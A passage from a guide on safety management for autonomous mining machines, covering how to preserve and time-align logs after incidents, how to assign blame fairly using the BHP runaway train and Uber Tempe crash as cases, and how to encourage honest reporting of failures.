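- The supervisor declares the loss within two minutes of the first alarm, and everyone in the area acknowledges the freeze before the crew set out.
- The supervisor's list matches the observers' list, including the vehicle without an alarm, and gives the right mode and reason for every stop.
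- Nobody goes closer than 50 metres before the supervisor has confirmed the truck's number and mode light, and nobody boards before locking the isolator.
- Nobody restores a link or deactivates a vehicle without the recovery leader's agreement.
- Every truck stays stopped until the missing person has answered.

The organisers should record how long the recovery takes but set no time limit, because a limit would give supervisors a reason to skip the roll call. If the mine fails any criterion, it should stop every truck in the autonomous area before sending anyone to a stranded one. It should follow this procedure until it has fixed the cause and passed the whole drill.

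## Finding out what happened and who should answer for it

After an accident or a near miss, the records that could explain it soon start to disappear. Many recorders overwrite their oldest data, and a technician who restarts a frozen server may erase any data held only in its memory. The first job in an investigation is therefore to save the records, before anyone asks who was at fault.

### Saving the records

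The operating company should appoint an investigator who neither supervised the machine nor managed the people who did. A workable procedure is:

1. Stop the overwriting. Once people are safe, nobody restarts, repairs or updates the machine, the network or the control system until somebody has copied its records.
2. Copy everything in the table below, for the whole shift and not just the last minute. Somebody may have entered a wrong boundary hours before a machine crossed it.
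3. Seal the copies. A computer calculates a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. If someone outside the company keeps the hash, anyone can later check that the file is the original.
4. Ask each person for their own account before showing them the logs, because people tend to adjust their memories to fit a record.
5. Correct the clocks and put all the events on one timeline.
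6. Work out what each person could have known at each moment.
7. Establish what failed and how to prevent it. Different people then decide whether anyone deserves discipline.

| Place | What to save | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Last heartbeat received, mode, brake and steering commands, detected obstacles | What the machine did and which command it was following |
| Network | Signal strength, lost and delayed messages, repairs and restarts | When the link failed and in which direction |
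| Control room | Commands with names, alarms, images of the screens, radio and telephone recordings | What the supervisor could see and hear |
| Office | Software and map versions, rosters, training, risk assessments, changes to procedures | How well the company had prepared people for the fault |

Investigators can easily overlook office records. When the ATSB examined BHP's runaway train, the company could not produce a risk assessment for the instruction for drivers to empty the air pipe, or the sheet supervisors had used to brief drivers on the change. The ATSB could not establish how much drivers had been told, which is central to judging the driver. It does not suggest that BHP hid anything.

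### Who should hold the logs

A company under investigation should not hold the only copy of the logs, because it could change or delete them. More often, it chooses which records to hand over, and even an honest company will look first for those that support its own explanation. Holding the only copy is also bad for the company, because if it loses a file by accident, nobody can tell that it was an accident.

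A mine can automatically send copies of its logs to an outside custodian during normal work, so that nobody has to decide to send them after an accident. The custodian could be the regulator or a firm that both the company and its staff accept, and the company keeps a working copy. Staff and their representatives should be able to see any record that the company uses against them. The manufacturer may be the only party able to decode some of the logs, but it has an interest in the result, so it should supply the decoding software as well as its reading of the data.

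Companies may object that logs reveal their production plans and contain recordings of staff. They can encrypt the copy stored outside the company, and a second party can hold the key until an investigation opens.

The investigation into the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the value of using several sources. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the backup driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data showed no alerts or entries at that time. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme, and video from inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put the phone.

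Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department took part in the investigation, and the NTSB still criticised Uber and the department. Companies can help investigate their own conduct, provided they don't control all the evidence.

### Correcting the clocks

Each recorder has its own clock, and a difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a truck's log shows its brakes coming on at 7:15:04.0, and the control room's log shows the truck's last message arriving at 7:15:02.0. The truck seems to have lost contact and then braked two seconds later, as it should. But if the truck's clock was 3.6 seconds fast, the truck braked at 7:15:00.4, while its messages were still arriving. Either something else made it brake, or the link from the control room to the truck had already failed.

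Messages that both sides recorded can reveal the difference between their clocks. The control room sends a message at t₁ by its own clock. The truck receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃, both by the truck's clock, and the reply reaches the control room at t₄. The truck's clock is then ahead by

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄))/2

If the four times are 10.0, 13.4, 13.5 and 10.5 seconds past the minute, the truck's clock is 3.2 seconds ahead. The formula assumes messages take equally long in both directions. The two messages took 0.4 seconds in total, so the result is wrong by at most 0.2 seconds, even if one message took all of that time.

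Clocks also drift, so the investigator should compare them before and after the event. If the truck's clock was 3.2 seconds ahead at 6:15 and 4.0 seconds ahead at 8:15, it was about 3.6 seconds ahead at 7:15. If no exchange of messages survives, the investigator can compare the clocks using an event that both recorders captured, such as the truck's horn on a radio recording. The timeline should show each event's original time, corrected time and possible error. If two events are closer together than that error, the investigator cannot tell which came first.

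### What a person could have known

Warning signs look obvious once investigators know how an accident ended, so they need to reconstruct what was visible at the time and how long the person supervising the system had to act. The NTSB did this for the Tempe crash by comparing the driver with an attentive one.

| Seconds before impact | The car | An attentive driver | The actual driver |
|---|---|---|---|
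| 5.6 | Detects an object about 107 metres ahead and classifies it as a vehicle | Might still be watching the curve | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Leaves the curve, 74 metres from the crash site | Could see the pedestrian enter the next lane | Is looking down |
| About 2 | Has still not predicted the pedestrian's path | Has a last chance to stop by braking hard | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back its brakes for a second | Can no longer stop in time | Is looking down |
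| About 1 | Is still holding back its brakes | Could only reduce the harm | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at about 63 km/h | Can do nothing useful | Starts to steer |

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. According to the NTSB's analysis, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, which partly answers the question.

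A recording does not necessarily show what a person saw. In a letter about the crash, the Arizona prosecutor Sheila Polk (2019) concluded that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver should have seen and when. NTSB investigators visited the road at night and found that the streetlights lit it well enough, although it looked dark in the video.

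In a control room, the investigator can replay the saved data at the same console, on the same version of the display software. In the 2019 dozer collision, the trainee's screen showed the relevant camera views in a small side panel. A log entry reading "video displayed" would have been true, but it would not have shown that the trainee could reasonably have noticed the danger.

### What happened to the BHP driver

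BHP notified the driver of his dismissal on 18 December 2018, six weeks after the runaway, according to AMSJ's *Driver of BHP runaway train sacked*. His lawyers called the dismissal a classic case of "have an accident, blame the worker not the system". AMSJ also says that the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, dismissed his claim ten days later. That appears to be wrong, because SBS News' *Settlement after BHP train derailment* reports that he took the case to the commission and later reached a confidential settlement with BHP, which doesn't show whether the dismissal was fair.

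After an internal investigation, BHP had blamed both "procedural non-compliance by the operator" and problems with integrating the electronic brakes. Dismissing the driver could deal with only the first. The ATSB's final report, published more than three years later, also found that the driver had omitted the safety-critical action of moving the brake handle to empty the air pipe.

The ATSB also explained why a driver could easily forget this step. BHP had issued 13 instructions about this kind of emergency in just over three years. The instruction that added the step put it in the same bullet point as two older actions and gave no reason for it. Drivers rarely faced the emergency, had no chance to practise for it and did not have to carry a copy of the procedure. This driver had never dealt with the fault and said nobody had told him the brakes would release after an hour. Three months earlier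 he had correctly answered a test question about the fault, but the question did not specifically mention securing the train.

The ATSB also faulted the company's system integration and risk assessment. Two scheduled reviews of its safety controls, in September 2017 and February 2018, left no record that anyone had considered whether drivers were following the new instruction. On the night, the train controller in Perth was already discussing handbrakes with the driver and could have asked about the handle, but the procedure did not require it.

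So the driver made a real mistake, but BHP dismissed him before the ATSB had established most of the company's own part in it.

### What happened to the Uber driver and to Uber

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She had looked down for about a third of the trip, once for 26 seconds. She had been trained, understood the system, and knew the company banned phone use while driving.

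The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one. It recorded video of the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched it. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, without fully replacing it. The company's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

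The criminal cases ended differently for the driver and the company. Polk took over the charging decision because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and returned the case. Her letter gives no detailed reasons, and she wrote it eight months before the NTSB published its findings on safety culture.

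Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber was partly to blame because it had left her alone in the car. They also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that the television programme was playing on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested this account.

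Uber did settle with the pedestrian's family, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state. A poor safety culture is not in itself a crime, so Polk may have applied the law correctly. Still, the only person convicted was the one with the least say over how Uber ran its tests.

### When nobody seems responsible

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or user answers for its actions. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame people for what they could not predict. He also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society would have to face a "responsibility gap".

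BHP's train does not fit this argument, because the release of its brakes was predictable and maintenance staff had seen it happen in a 2017 test. The Uber car is a better test, because its software kept changing its classification of what it detected between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence. But Uber's engineers could have predicted that people would cross outside crosswalks. The software did not account for this, although Uber trained its drivers to expect it and its cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times.

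The best reply to Matthias is that companies can assign duties in advance, as in the table of responsibilities for a driverless mine. An engineer can be responsible for limiting a learned controller's commands, testing it and stopping it when it goes wrong, without being able to predict what it will do. At the ENEOS plant, for example, somebody chose the limits on the controller's valves, even though the controller may behave unexpectedly.

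This reply leaves some gaps. People may carry out all their duties properly and a machine may still hurt someone in a way nobody foresaw. An assigned duty then determines who must explain the accident, compensate the victim and fix the machine, but it doesn't make that person guilty. It may be right to blame nobody, provided someone still has to do those things.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

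In practice, people can usually find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. Elish compares the person nearest the machine to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a description of her work published by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation.

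Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, because Matthias asks who deserves blame and Elish describes who receives it. A responsibility gap could even create a crumple zone, if people want somebody to answer and only one person was there. But Elish's cases are famous accidents, so they can't show how often crumple zones occur.

The near miss in Western Australia is probably the clearest example among the industrial cases. The regulator listed mistakes by the two workers about to board the trucks among the direct causes, although they had no control over the colleague whose action let the trucks move. BHP's driver is a less clear example because he had full control of the handle, even though he had almost no control over the decisions that had made it so important.

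The Uber driver fits Elish's description least well, because she had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them. Her case still resembles it in that she faced most of the legal consequences, although the company had removed several protections that could have saved the pedestrian when the driver looked away. Even if she was negligent, she may have taken more than her share of the blame.

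### Tracking and tracing

The theory of meaningful human control tries to specify what people need before they can fairly be responsible for a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed it from the philosophical debate on free will. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
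- Tracing: what the system does is traceable to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, with a proper moral understanding of it.

A system can meet the tracking condition with nobody steering it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control depends more on whether the system's behaviour changes with people's reasons and intentions than on a direct causal connection. A truck that stops by itself for a pedestrian may meet the condition, while a truck driven remotely may fail it if the supervisor can't see the pedestrian.

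BHP's train and the Uber car both failed the tracking condition. People had a very strong reason to keep the train still until somebody had secured it, but its brakes released on a timer meant to save batteries. A slower impact might have saved the pedestrian's life, but the designers had programmed the car not to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The tracing condition works less well for the train. After the 2017 test, BHP's maintenance staff and its supplier understood what the brakes would do, so at least one person had the necessary knowledge. The driver, who had to act on it, said he did not. If knowledge anywhere in the organisation is enough, a company can meet the condition even if the driver doesn't know. A stricter version would require the person who must act to know why the action matters and to have the time and means to do it. By that standard, the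 Uber driver was more responsible than the train driver, because she understood her task and could have done it.

The theory of meaningful human control is hard to apply more precisely than this. Liu and Xu note that it has no agreed definition and is more a philosophy of control than a theory people can act on. It is most useful before an accident, as a reason to doubt any safety plan that merely puts a person beside the machine. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that a person's involvement does not guarantee that they can act effectively, especially when the machine works too fast.

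### The case for blaming individuals

If every mistake is blamed on "the system", people may stop taking care. A supervisor who watches television at the console has chosen to do so, and the prospect of losing a job or going to court can discourage that choice. Other safeguards cannot entirely replace this deterrent, because no company can check every decision its staff make.

Victims also have a claim to accountability. A pedestrian's family can reasonably feel cheated if everyone involved points to someone else's contribution. The prosecutor in Arizona told the court that the driver had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Colleagues have a claim too. In a sample of 14 emergencies on BHP's railway, drivers emptied the pipe in five, and those who remembered could fairly ask why forgetting should have no consequences.

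Australian tribunals accept that one serious mistake can justify dismissal. Ayling and Reid (2019), in *Make no mistake (lest you are sacked)*, describe a crane operator who was dismissed over a single incident after almost four decades, a decision the Fair Work Commission's Full Bench upheld. The lawyers add that employers must weigh the seriousness of the incident against mitigating factors, and should train staff and make sure they know the safety policies. BHP's handling of its new instruction would have been a weakness on that last point.

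Another BHP case shows how much the type of conduct matters. A driver at the company's Saraji mine fell asleep for a moment, and his truck touched the bank beside the road. Owner Driver's *FWC upholds driver dismissal over microsleep event* reports that he then drove on for about two kilometres before stopping. BHP dismissed him, citing his failure to report the event properly and preserve the scene, and the commission backed the company. The threat of dismissal might persuade drivers to stop and call for help after falling asleep, though it won't prevent them from falling asleep in the first place.

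That distinction is the best reply to the case for blame, because punishment deters choices much better than lapses of memory. Victims deserve an honest explanation and a real effort to prevent a repeat, and punishing one employee provides neither. Individual blame can also reach above the lowest rank. Managers at Uber decided to put one person in each car and left the driver videos unwatched, so investigators should examine what those managers knew as carefully as what the driver saw.

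### The substitution test

Investigators use the substitution test to ask whether a similarly trained person, with the same information and under the same pressures, would have done the same. If so, dismissing the person who made the mistake will not prevent the next one, because the replacement is likely to repeat it.

BHP had unusually good evidence of how often drivers failed to empty the brake pipe in an emergency. After the runaway, the company reviewed 14 emergencies in which drivers should have done so, including the accident itself. According to the ATSB, drivers left out the step in nine of them, and six of those nine happened where a train could have run away. Excluding the accident, drivers left it out in eight of 13 emergencies, or 62 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 86 per cent, and BHP chose which events to review. Even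 so, the driver in the accident had done what many of his colleagues did. BHP could have found this out before the accident by checking the same records.

The test is harder to apply to the Uber driver. The NTSB calls long periods of looking away a typical effect of complacency about automation, and she had completed the same trip 73 times. But many people who look away for five seconds would not stream a television programme throughout a shift. Uber could have compared her with other drivers by reviewing a random sample of its camera footage, but its supervisors rarely watched it, so there is no good public evidence of how common her behaviour was.

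Common behaviour isn't always acceptable. If every supervisor on a night shift watches films, all of them are negligent, and so is a manager who knows about it and does nothing. The operating company should therefore also ask whether the person knowingly broke a rule they understood and could have followed.

| | Colleagues would probably have done the same | Colleagues would probably have acted differently |
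|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Change the task or the equipment, as BHP needed to do | Check training, health and fatigue |
| Knowing breach | Find out why managers tolerated it, then enforce the rule for everyone | Discipline may be fair |

The company can run the test by giving colleagues the same task in a simulator, or by describing the situation up to the moment of decision without revealing how it ended. Asking them afterwards what they would have done gives much weaker evidence, because most people will say they would have remembered the handle. Results from a small group are also weak evidence, since even if ten colleagues all get it right, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 26 per cent.

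### Rehearsing an investigation

The operating company can test its investigation procedure by staging a stop that causes no harm. The organisers of the test set one recorder's clock three seconds wrong, then cut the link to an empty truck and note the time. They also remove one file from the company's copy of the logs. One team investigates using the company's copy, and another uses only the copy held outside the company. Neither team knows what the organisers did.

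Both teams should put the events in the right order and find the faulty clock. The first team should notice the missing file, and the second should be able to recover it. Each should also state what the supervisor could see at three moments chosen by the organisers, who compare the answers with a video of the real screen. If the teams fail, the company should fix the recorders or the custody arrangements and repeat the exercise. It should not discipline anyone based on those logs alone until the teams pass.

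## Getting staff to report failures honestly

An investigation can start only if somebody knows that something went wrong. Suppose a supervisor notices that the position shown for truck 14 is ten minutes old, finds the truck by radio and corrects the display. Nobody was near the truck and nobody else knows about the error, so the supervisor can choose whether to report it.

### Why a supervisor may say nothing

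The most common reason people don't report a failure is that nobody was hurt. For *Construction Workers’ Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) sent a survey to 614 members of an American union, mostly plumbers and pipefitters. Of the 135 who replied, 36 said they had failed to report an injury at work, and 26 of those had thought the injury was too small to report. Losing track of a truck for ten minutes injures nobody, so it probably seems even less worth reporting.

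Fear was the next theme. Nine of the 36 worried that contractors would not hire them again, eight feared losing their current job, and six did not want their foreman to see them as complainers. The numbers are small and most people did not answer the survey, but the fears are reasonable, because supervisors may be reporting their own mistakes and staff remember cases such as BHP's dismissal of its train driver. Lefsrud, a professor of risk at the University of Alberta, writes that many mine workers were more afraid of the consequences of reporting hazards than of the hazards themselves.

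Contractors' staff have more to fear from reporting failures, because a company can choose not to ask them back. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a Korean study, notes that temporary workers may hesitate to report injuries for this reason. The technician who repairs a mine's radio masts may be in the same position.

Reporting also takes time and may slow production. Four of the 36 construction workers said that reporting made them fall behind, and four feared that it would lead to a new safety rule that made their job harder. *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013) found that employees who felt under high production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that short-term rises in metal prices substantially increased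 injury rates and breaches of safety rules in American metal mines. If miners also report less when they are busy, the real increase in injuries was larger than the recorded one.

Finally, people stop reporting when they think nothing will change. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* lists managers ignoring earlier reports as one reason workers stay silent. The problem may be worse when the fault lies with another organisation. Ivey Business Journal's *Mistakes Happen* gives the example of pharmacy staff who may not report errors caused by a doctor's handwriting because they feel unable to influence the doctor. A supervisor may feel the same about repeated dropouts on a network that another company runs.

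### Better-led teams that reported more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors. Across eight units, she instead found higher detected error rates where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

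Edmondson argues that the number of errors detected depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A second researcher, who did not know her results or hypothesis, interviewed and observed staff in the same units. In the two units that reported the most errors, nurses said they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about mistakes, because mistakes with such toxic drugs were serious. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that in a more punitive unit, a nurse was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake.

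The study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors went undetected. The better-led units may actually have made more errors, for example because their patients needed more drugs. The interviews suggest that a difference in honesty is the more likely explanation, but they cannot show how much of the tenfold gap it explains.

The differences were between units of the same hospital, and Edmondson attributed them to groups of about four to 20 people. A control room crew is about that size, so one shift at a mine may report almost everything and the next almost nothing. A site-wide average would hide this.

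### Reports that go no further than the company

An injury can be missing from the official figures because the worker didn't report it to the employer or because the employer didn't report it to the authorities, as Washington State University explains on its page about Tahira Probst's research.

The best-known figures mainly concern reporting by employers. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti studied 37 construction companies, with about 2,400 workers, that were building a semiconductor factory. They compared the injury log each company must keep under American law with the injuries reported to the project's insurance programme. Companies with a poor safety climate, meaning that staff saw safety as a low priority, had left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent for companies with a good climate.

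The injuries had reached the insurer, so somebody must already have reported most of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence about companies' record-keeping than about workers' silence. It also does not prove that a better climate causes better records, because the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways, such as size. In Washington State, workplaces with fewer than 50 employees reported 63 per cent of compensation claims to the official injury survey, and those with 1,000 or more reported 86 per cent, according to Safety News Alert.

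Some records are missing because of honest errors, while others are left out deliberately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American figures, mentions frightened employees, complex definitions and employers who do not know the rules. An engineer writing in ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, recalls a metals plant that won a company award for the lowest injury rate in its division. After a celebration for more than 1,000 employees, it emerged that the safety manager had falsified the data.

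Newer research has not produced a single reliable figure for under-reporting. The systematic review *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* found that it was common but that its level varied with the method of measurement. According to AusIMM, an Australian professional body, a report by the consultancy Sentis found that one in four incidents and near misses in mining goes unreported. Sentis sells advice on safety culture, so this figure needs caution. None of these studies looked at control rooms for autonomous machines, where a failure may not result in an injury or insurance claim that can be counted.

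### Bonuses for low counts

Many companies pay staff for having few recorded injuries. E&MJ, a mining magazine, describes a study of five mines. Four of them offered every miner money or another reward if nobody reported an injury during a set period, such as a month. If one miner reported an injury, all their colleagues lost the reward too.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, begins with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The case shows that a workplace with a low injury rate can still have a serious hazard, but it doesn't show that the bonuses stopped workers from reporting hazards.

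There is little direct evidence on how bonuses affect reporting. GAO found only two studies, and neither found an effect. One relied on nurses' impressions of how often colleagues reported injuries, which could have been wrong. Experts and industry officials still told GAO that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting, and that drug tests after an incident may also do so. In 2010, an estimated 22 per cent of American manufacturers had such rewards and 56 per cent had such tests.

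An operating company can drop these bonuses without waiting for better studies, because they reward staff as much for not reporting failures as for working safely. About 14 per cent of manufacturers instead rewarded behaviour such as reporting near misses or suggesting improvements. This is better, although paying for each report would produce many trivial ones. It makes more sense to reward a crew when one of its reports leads to a repair that works.

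### Why fewer reports can mean more failures

Suppose two mines rely on staff to report each time a supervisor loses track of a machine. The first has 80 such events in a year and staff report 30 per cent of them, which gives 24 reports. The second has 40 and staff report 90 per cent, which gives 36. A manager who saw only the reports would praise the first mine, although it had twice as many failures.

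The same error can make an improvement look like a decline. If the first mine cut its events from 80 to 60 while its staff began to report 60 per cent of them, reports would rise from 24 to 36. The mine would be safer and its staff more honest, but its figures would look 50 per cent worse. The count of reports is useful only alongside an estimate of how many events staff did not report.

### Estimating the events nobody reported

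Automatic logs make such an estimate possible. The operating company first defines an event that a computer can find, such as a truck's position going more than ten seconds without an update while the truck may be moving. It then matches the logged events with those that staff reported.

Suppose that in six months the logs catch 60 events, staff report 40, and 24 appear on both lists. Staff reported 24 of the 60 logged events, or 40 per cent. If they also reported 40 per cent of the events that the logs missed, their 40 reports are 40 per cent of the total. The total is therefore

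N = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different events, so about 24 are missing from both. Because of chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 125.

Biologists use this method to count fish, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers applied it to injuries using five sets of records from Michigan for 1999 to 2001, and estimated that 67 per cent went unreported, according to another article in ISHN.

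The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that staff are equally likely to report an event whether or not the logs recorded it. This is often untrue. When a truck loses its link and brakes hard on a busy ramp, the logs record it and everybody sees it, but when a screen shows the wrong mode for a parked truck, both the logs and the staff may miss it. The table shows how this could distort the result.

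| | Actual events | In the logs | Reported by staff | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous events | 40 | 30 | 28 | 21 | 40 |
| Quiet events | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 | 120 |
| All together | 160 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |

The totals match those in the first example, but there were really 160 events, and staff reported 25 per cent of them rather than 40 per cent. Estimating each type separately gives the right answer here. A mine should therefore separate events by type, shift and place before calculating the estimate. But with only three matches among the quiet events, a real estimate for that group would be very rough.

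The estimate can also be too high. If supervisors don't report an event because they know the computer has recorded it, fewer events appear on both lists. With 12 matches instead of 24, the estimate would double to 200. Poor matching has the same effect, for instance when a supervisor writes "about 2 am" and the log records 2:17. The estimate also leaves out events that neither list could contain, such as a wrong boundary that the control system uses and the staff accept.

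### Limited immunity for pilots

Since 1975, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, has had a program that encourages people to report their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021).

Each report sent to NASA has a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps the strip, returns it to the sender as a receipt and keeps no copy, then removes any other details that could identify people. The FAA does not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

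The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. The receipt then protects the pilot from a fine or suspension under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known about it.

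The immunity covers only the penalty, so the FAA can still record a violation. The programme also accepts reports about unmanned aircraft. A crew could report a frozen console like those that preceded the crash at Nogales, but the immunity would not cover the crash itself.

The FAA states that nobody has breached the programme's confidentiality under NASA's management. That record gives pilots good reason to trust the programme, but it does not show how many would have reported without the waiver. The people who handle the reports also know the work. NASA says they include active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics. A mine could copy this by having former supervisors from other sites read its reports.

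### Who decides what was an honest mistake?

A just culture requires somebody to decide which acts were honest mistakes and which were reckless. A manager making that decision may prefer to blame a supervisor's recklessness rather than the staffing. The decision also tends to depend on the outcome, because the same lapse looks worse after a collision. Staff who cannot predict the decision may stay silent even when the policy would have protected them.

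Inadvertent and deliberate acts are particularly hard to tell apart in a control room. AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, written for pilots, warns that this condition can complicate a waiver. If a link alarm has sounded falsely 40 times in one night, a supervisor may silence it and later miss a real failure. The supervisor silenced the alarm deliberately but did not mean to miss the failure. A mine that copied the FAA's wording might refuse to protect this supervisor, although it needs this report more than most, because the report would reveal an alarm that nobody can work with.

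A mine should protect people who report a shortcut they took to get the job done, unless they knew it put somebody in danger. A panel of three can apply this rule. The staff should choose one member, the company should choose another, and the third should come from outside. The panel should first judge the act without knowing whether anyone was hurt, and should publish its decisions without names so that staff can see which shortcuts are protected.

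Critics also object that immunity could let a negligent supervisor, such as one who spent the shift watching films, escape punishment by filing a report. The FAA's conditions prevent much of this, because they exclude deliberate violations and accidents, and a pilot cannot use the waiver repeatedly. The company also gives up fewer chances to punish people than it seems to, since it would never have heard of many of these events without the report. If protection raised reporting from 10 to 40 events in every 100, the company would learn about 30 more hazards while punishing a few people less.

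That argument is weaker where logs record almost everything. A company with complete logs would learn of many events anyway, so waiving punishment means giving up real opportunities to punish. Staff also know that the company can find the same facts in the logs, so a promise not to use the report itself against them gives them little protection. In a control room, the promise that matters is therefore to waive punishment, whatever the source of the evidence.

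Confidentiality is also harder at a mine than in a national reporting system. If three supervisors were on duty, removing the name from a report about truck 14 on Tuesday night does very little to hide who wrote it. Several mines could protect people better by pooling their reports and publishing them some weeks later without the site or date. The engineers repairing the fault still need the details, so whoever reads the original report must be able to pass on technical facts without saying who supplied them.

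### The warning at BHP in March 2017

Honest reporting achieves little if the company does not follow it up. On 27 March 2017, a BHP train stopped after losing its cable connection. After putting on handbrakes, the driver noticed a question mark on the cab's screen and asked the maintenance centre about it. That report led BHP to discover that its electronic brakes had a time limit.

The driver had generally followed the instructions in force and had not seen the brakes release, so the report did not mention the real danger. BHP still found the danger and changed its instructions within nine days. Up to that point, the system had worked well.

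The follow-up was weaker. The driver of the later runaway had signed for the new instruction, but his signature didn't prove that he understood it. ATSB investigators found that the latest drivers' manual still left out the new step of emptying the air pipe. On the morning before the runaway, a supervisor discussed an updated version of the instruction with the driver and some colleagues. The driver remembered a discussion of when to call an emergency, but nothing about the brake handle.

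BHP could not have relied on drivers to report that they were leaving out the step because, as the ATSB points out, people often fail to notice their own omissions. The trains' event recorders could have shown the omissions, but BHP reviewed the earlier emergencies only after the runaway.

In 2013, 2015 and 2016, suppliers modifying the automatic train protection system also warned BHP about conditions that could lead to unintended train movement. The ATSB found no sign that BHP had included this information in its risk assessment. Checking how drivers were using the new instruction might have prevented the accident, but more honesty from them probably would not have.

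### British Columbia's weekly summaries

Staff are more likely to report failures if they can see that their reports are used, and publishing the reports is one way to show this. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 13 to 19 October lists 14 incidents at the province's mines on a single page. It describes each in one to four sentences and names no mine, company or worker.

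Four of the 14 cases involved autonomous operations. In two, a truck caught fire. In the third, a loaded truck gave slip warnings on its way down a ramp, slid about 20 metres and spun round in its own lane. In the fourth, a worker entered an active autonomous zone without proper lockout or exclusion zones. A supervisor at another mine could read this account in two minutes and check how their own trucks respond to a slip warning.

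The summary is less useful for working out causes or rates. It omits how close the trucks came to the worker, how anyone discovered the entry and what the mine changed afterwards. Readers cannot tell whether the four incidents happened at one mine or four, or how many hours the trucks had run. The only advice at the end is about falls.

It also covers only incidents that mines have to report, and none of the four mentions a lost link. If a truck vanished from a screen for ten minutes without harming anybody, the event might never appear. An operating company can use the same format for its own staff, include those events, and add a line on each about what it has changed.

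### Setting up a reporting system

The procedure below adapts the aviation programme to a control room and tries to avoid what went wrong at BHP.

1. Define what to report. A simple rule is to report any time when somebody did not know a machine's position, mode, task or identity and needed to know it, even if nothing happened. If the rule mentions only "incidents", staff will leave out everything that ended well.
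2. Deal with the danger first. A supervisor who has lost track of a truck calls it out by radio at once. The written report comes later and does not replace any report that the law requires.
3. Make reporting quick. A button on the console saves the last ten minutes of data and the supervisor adds a sentence or two, with paid time at the end of the shift to finish. A form that takes half an hour will mostly collect serious events.
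4. Send the report to somebody who has no say over the reporter's job, pay or roster. Contractors' staff use the same route, and the contract forbids the operating company to remove a worker or penalise the contractor because of a report. There must also be a way to report a manager's decision without going through that manager.
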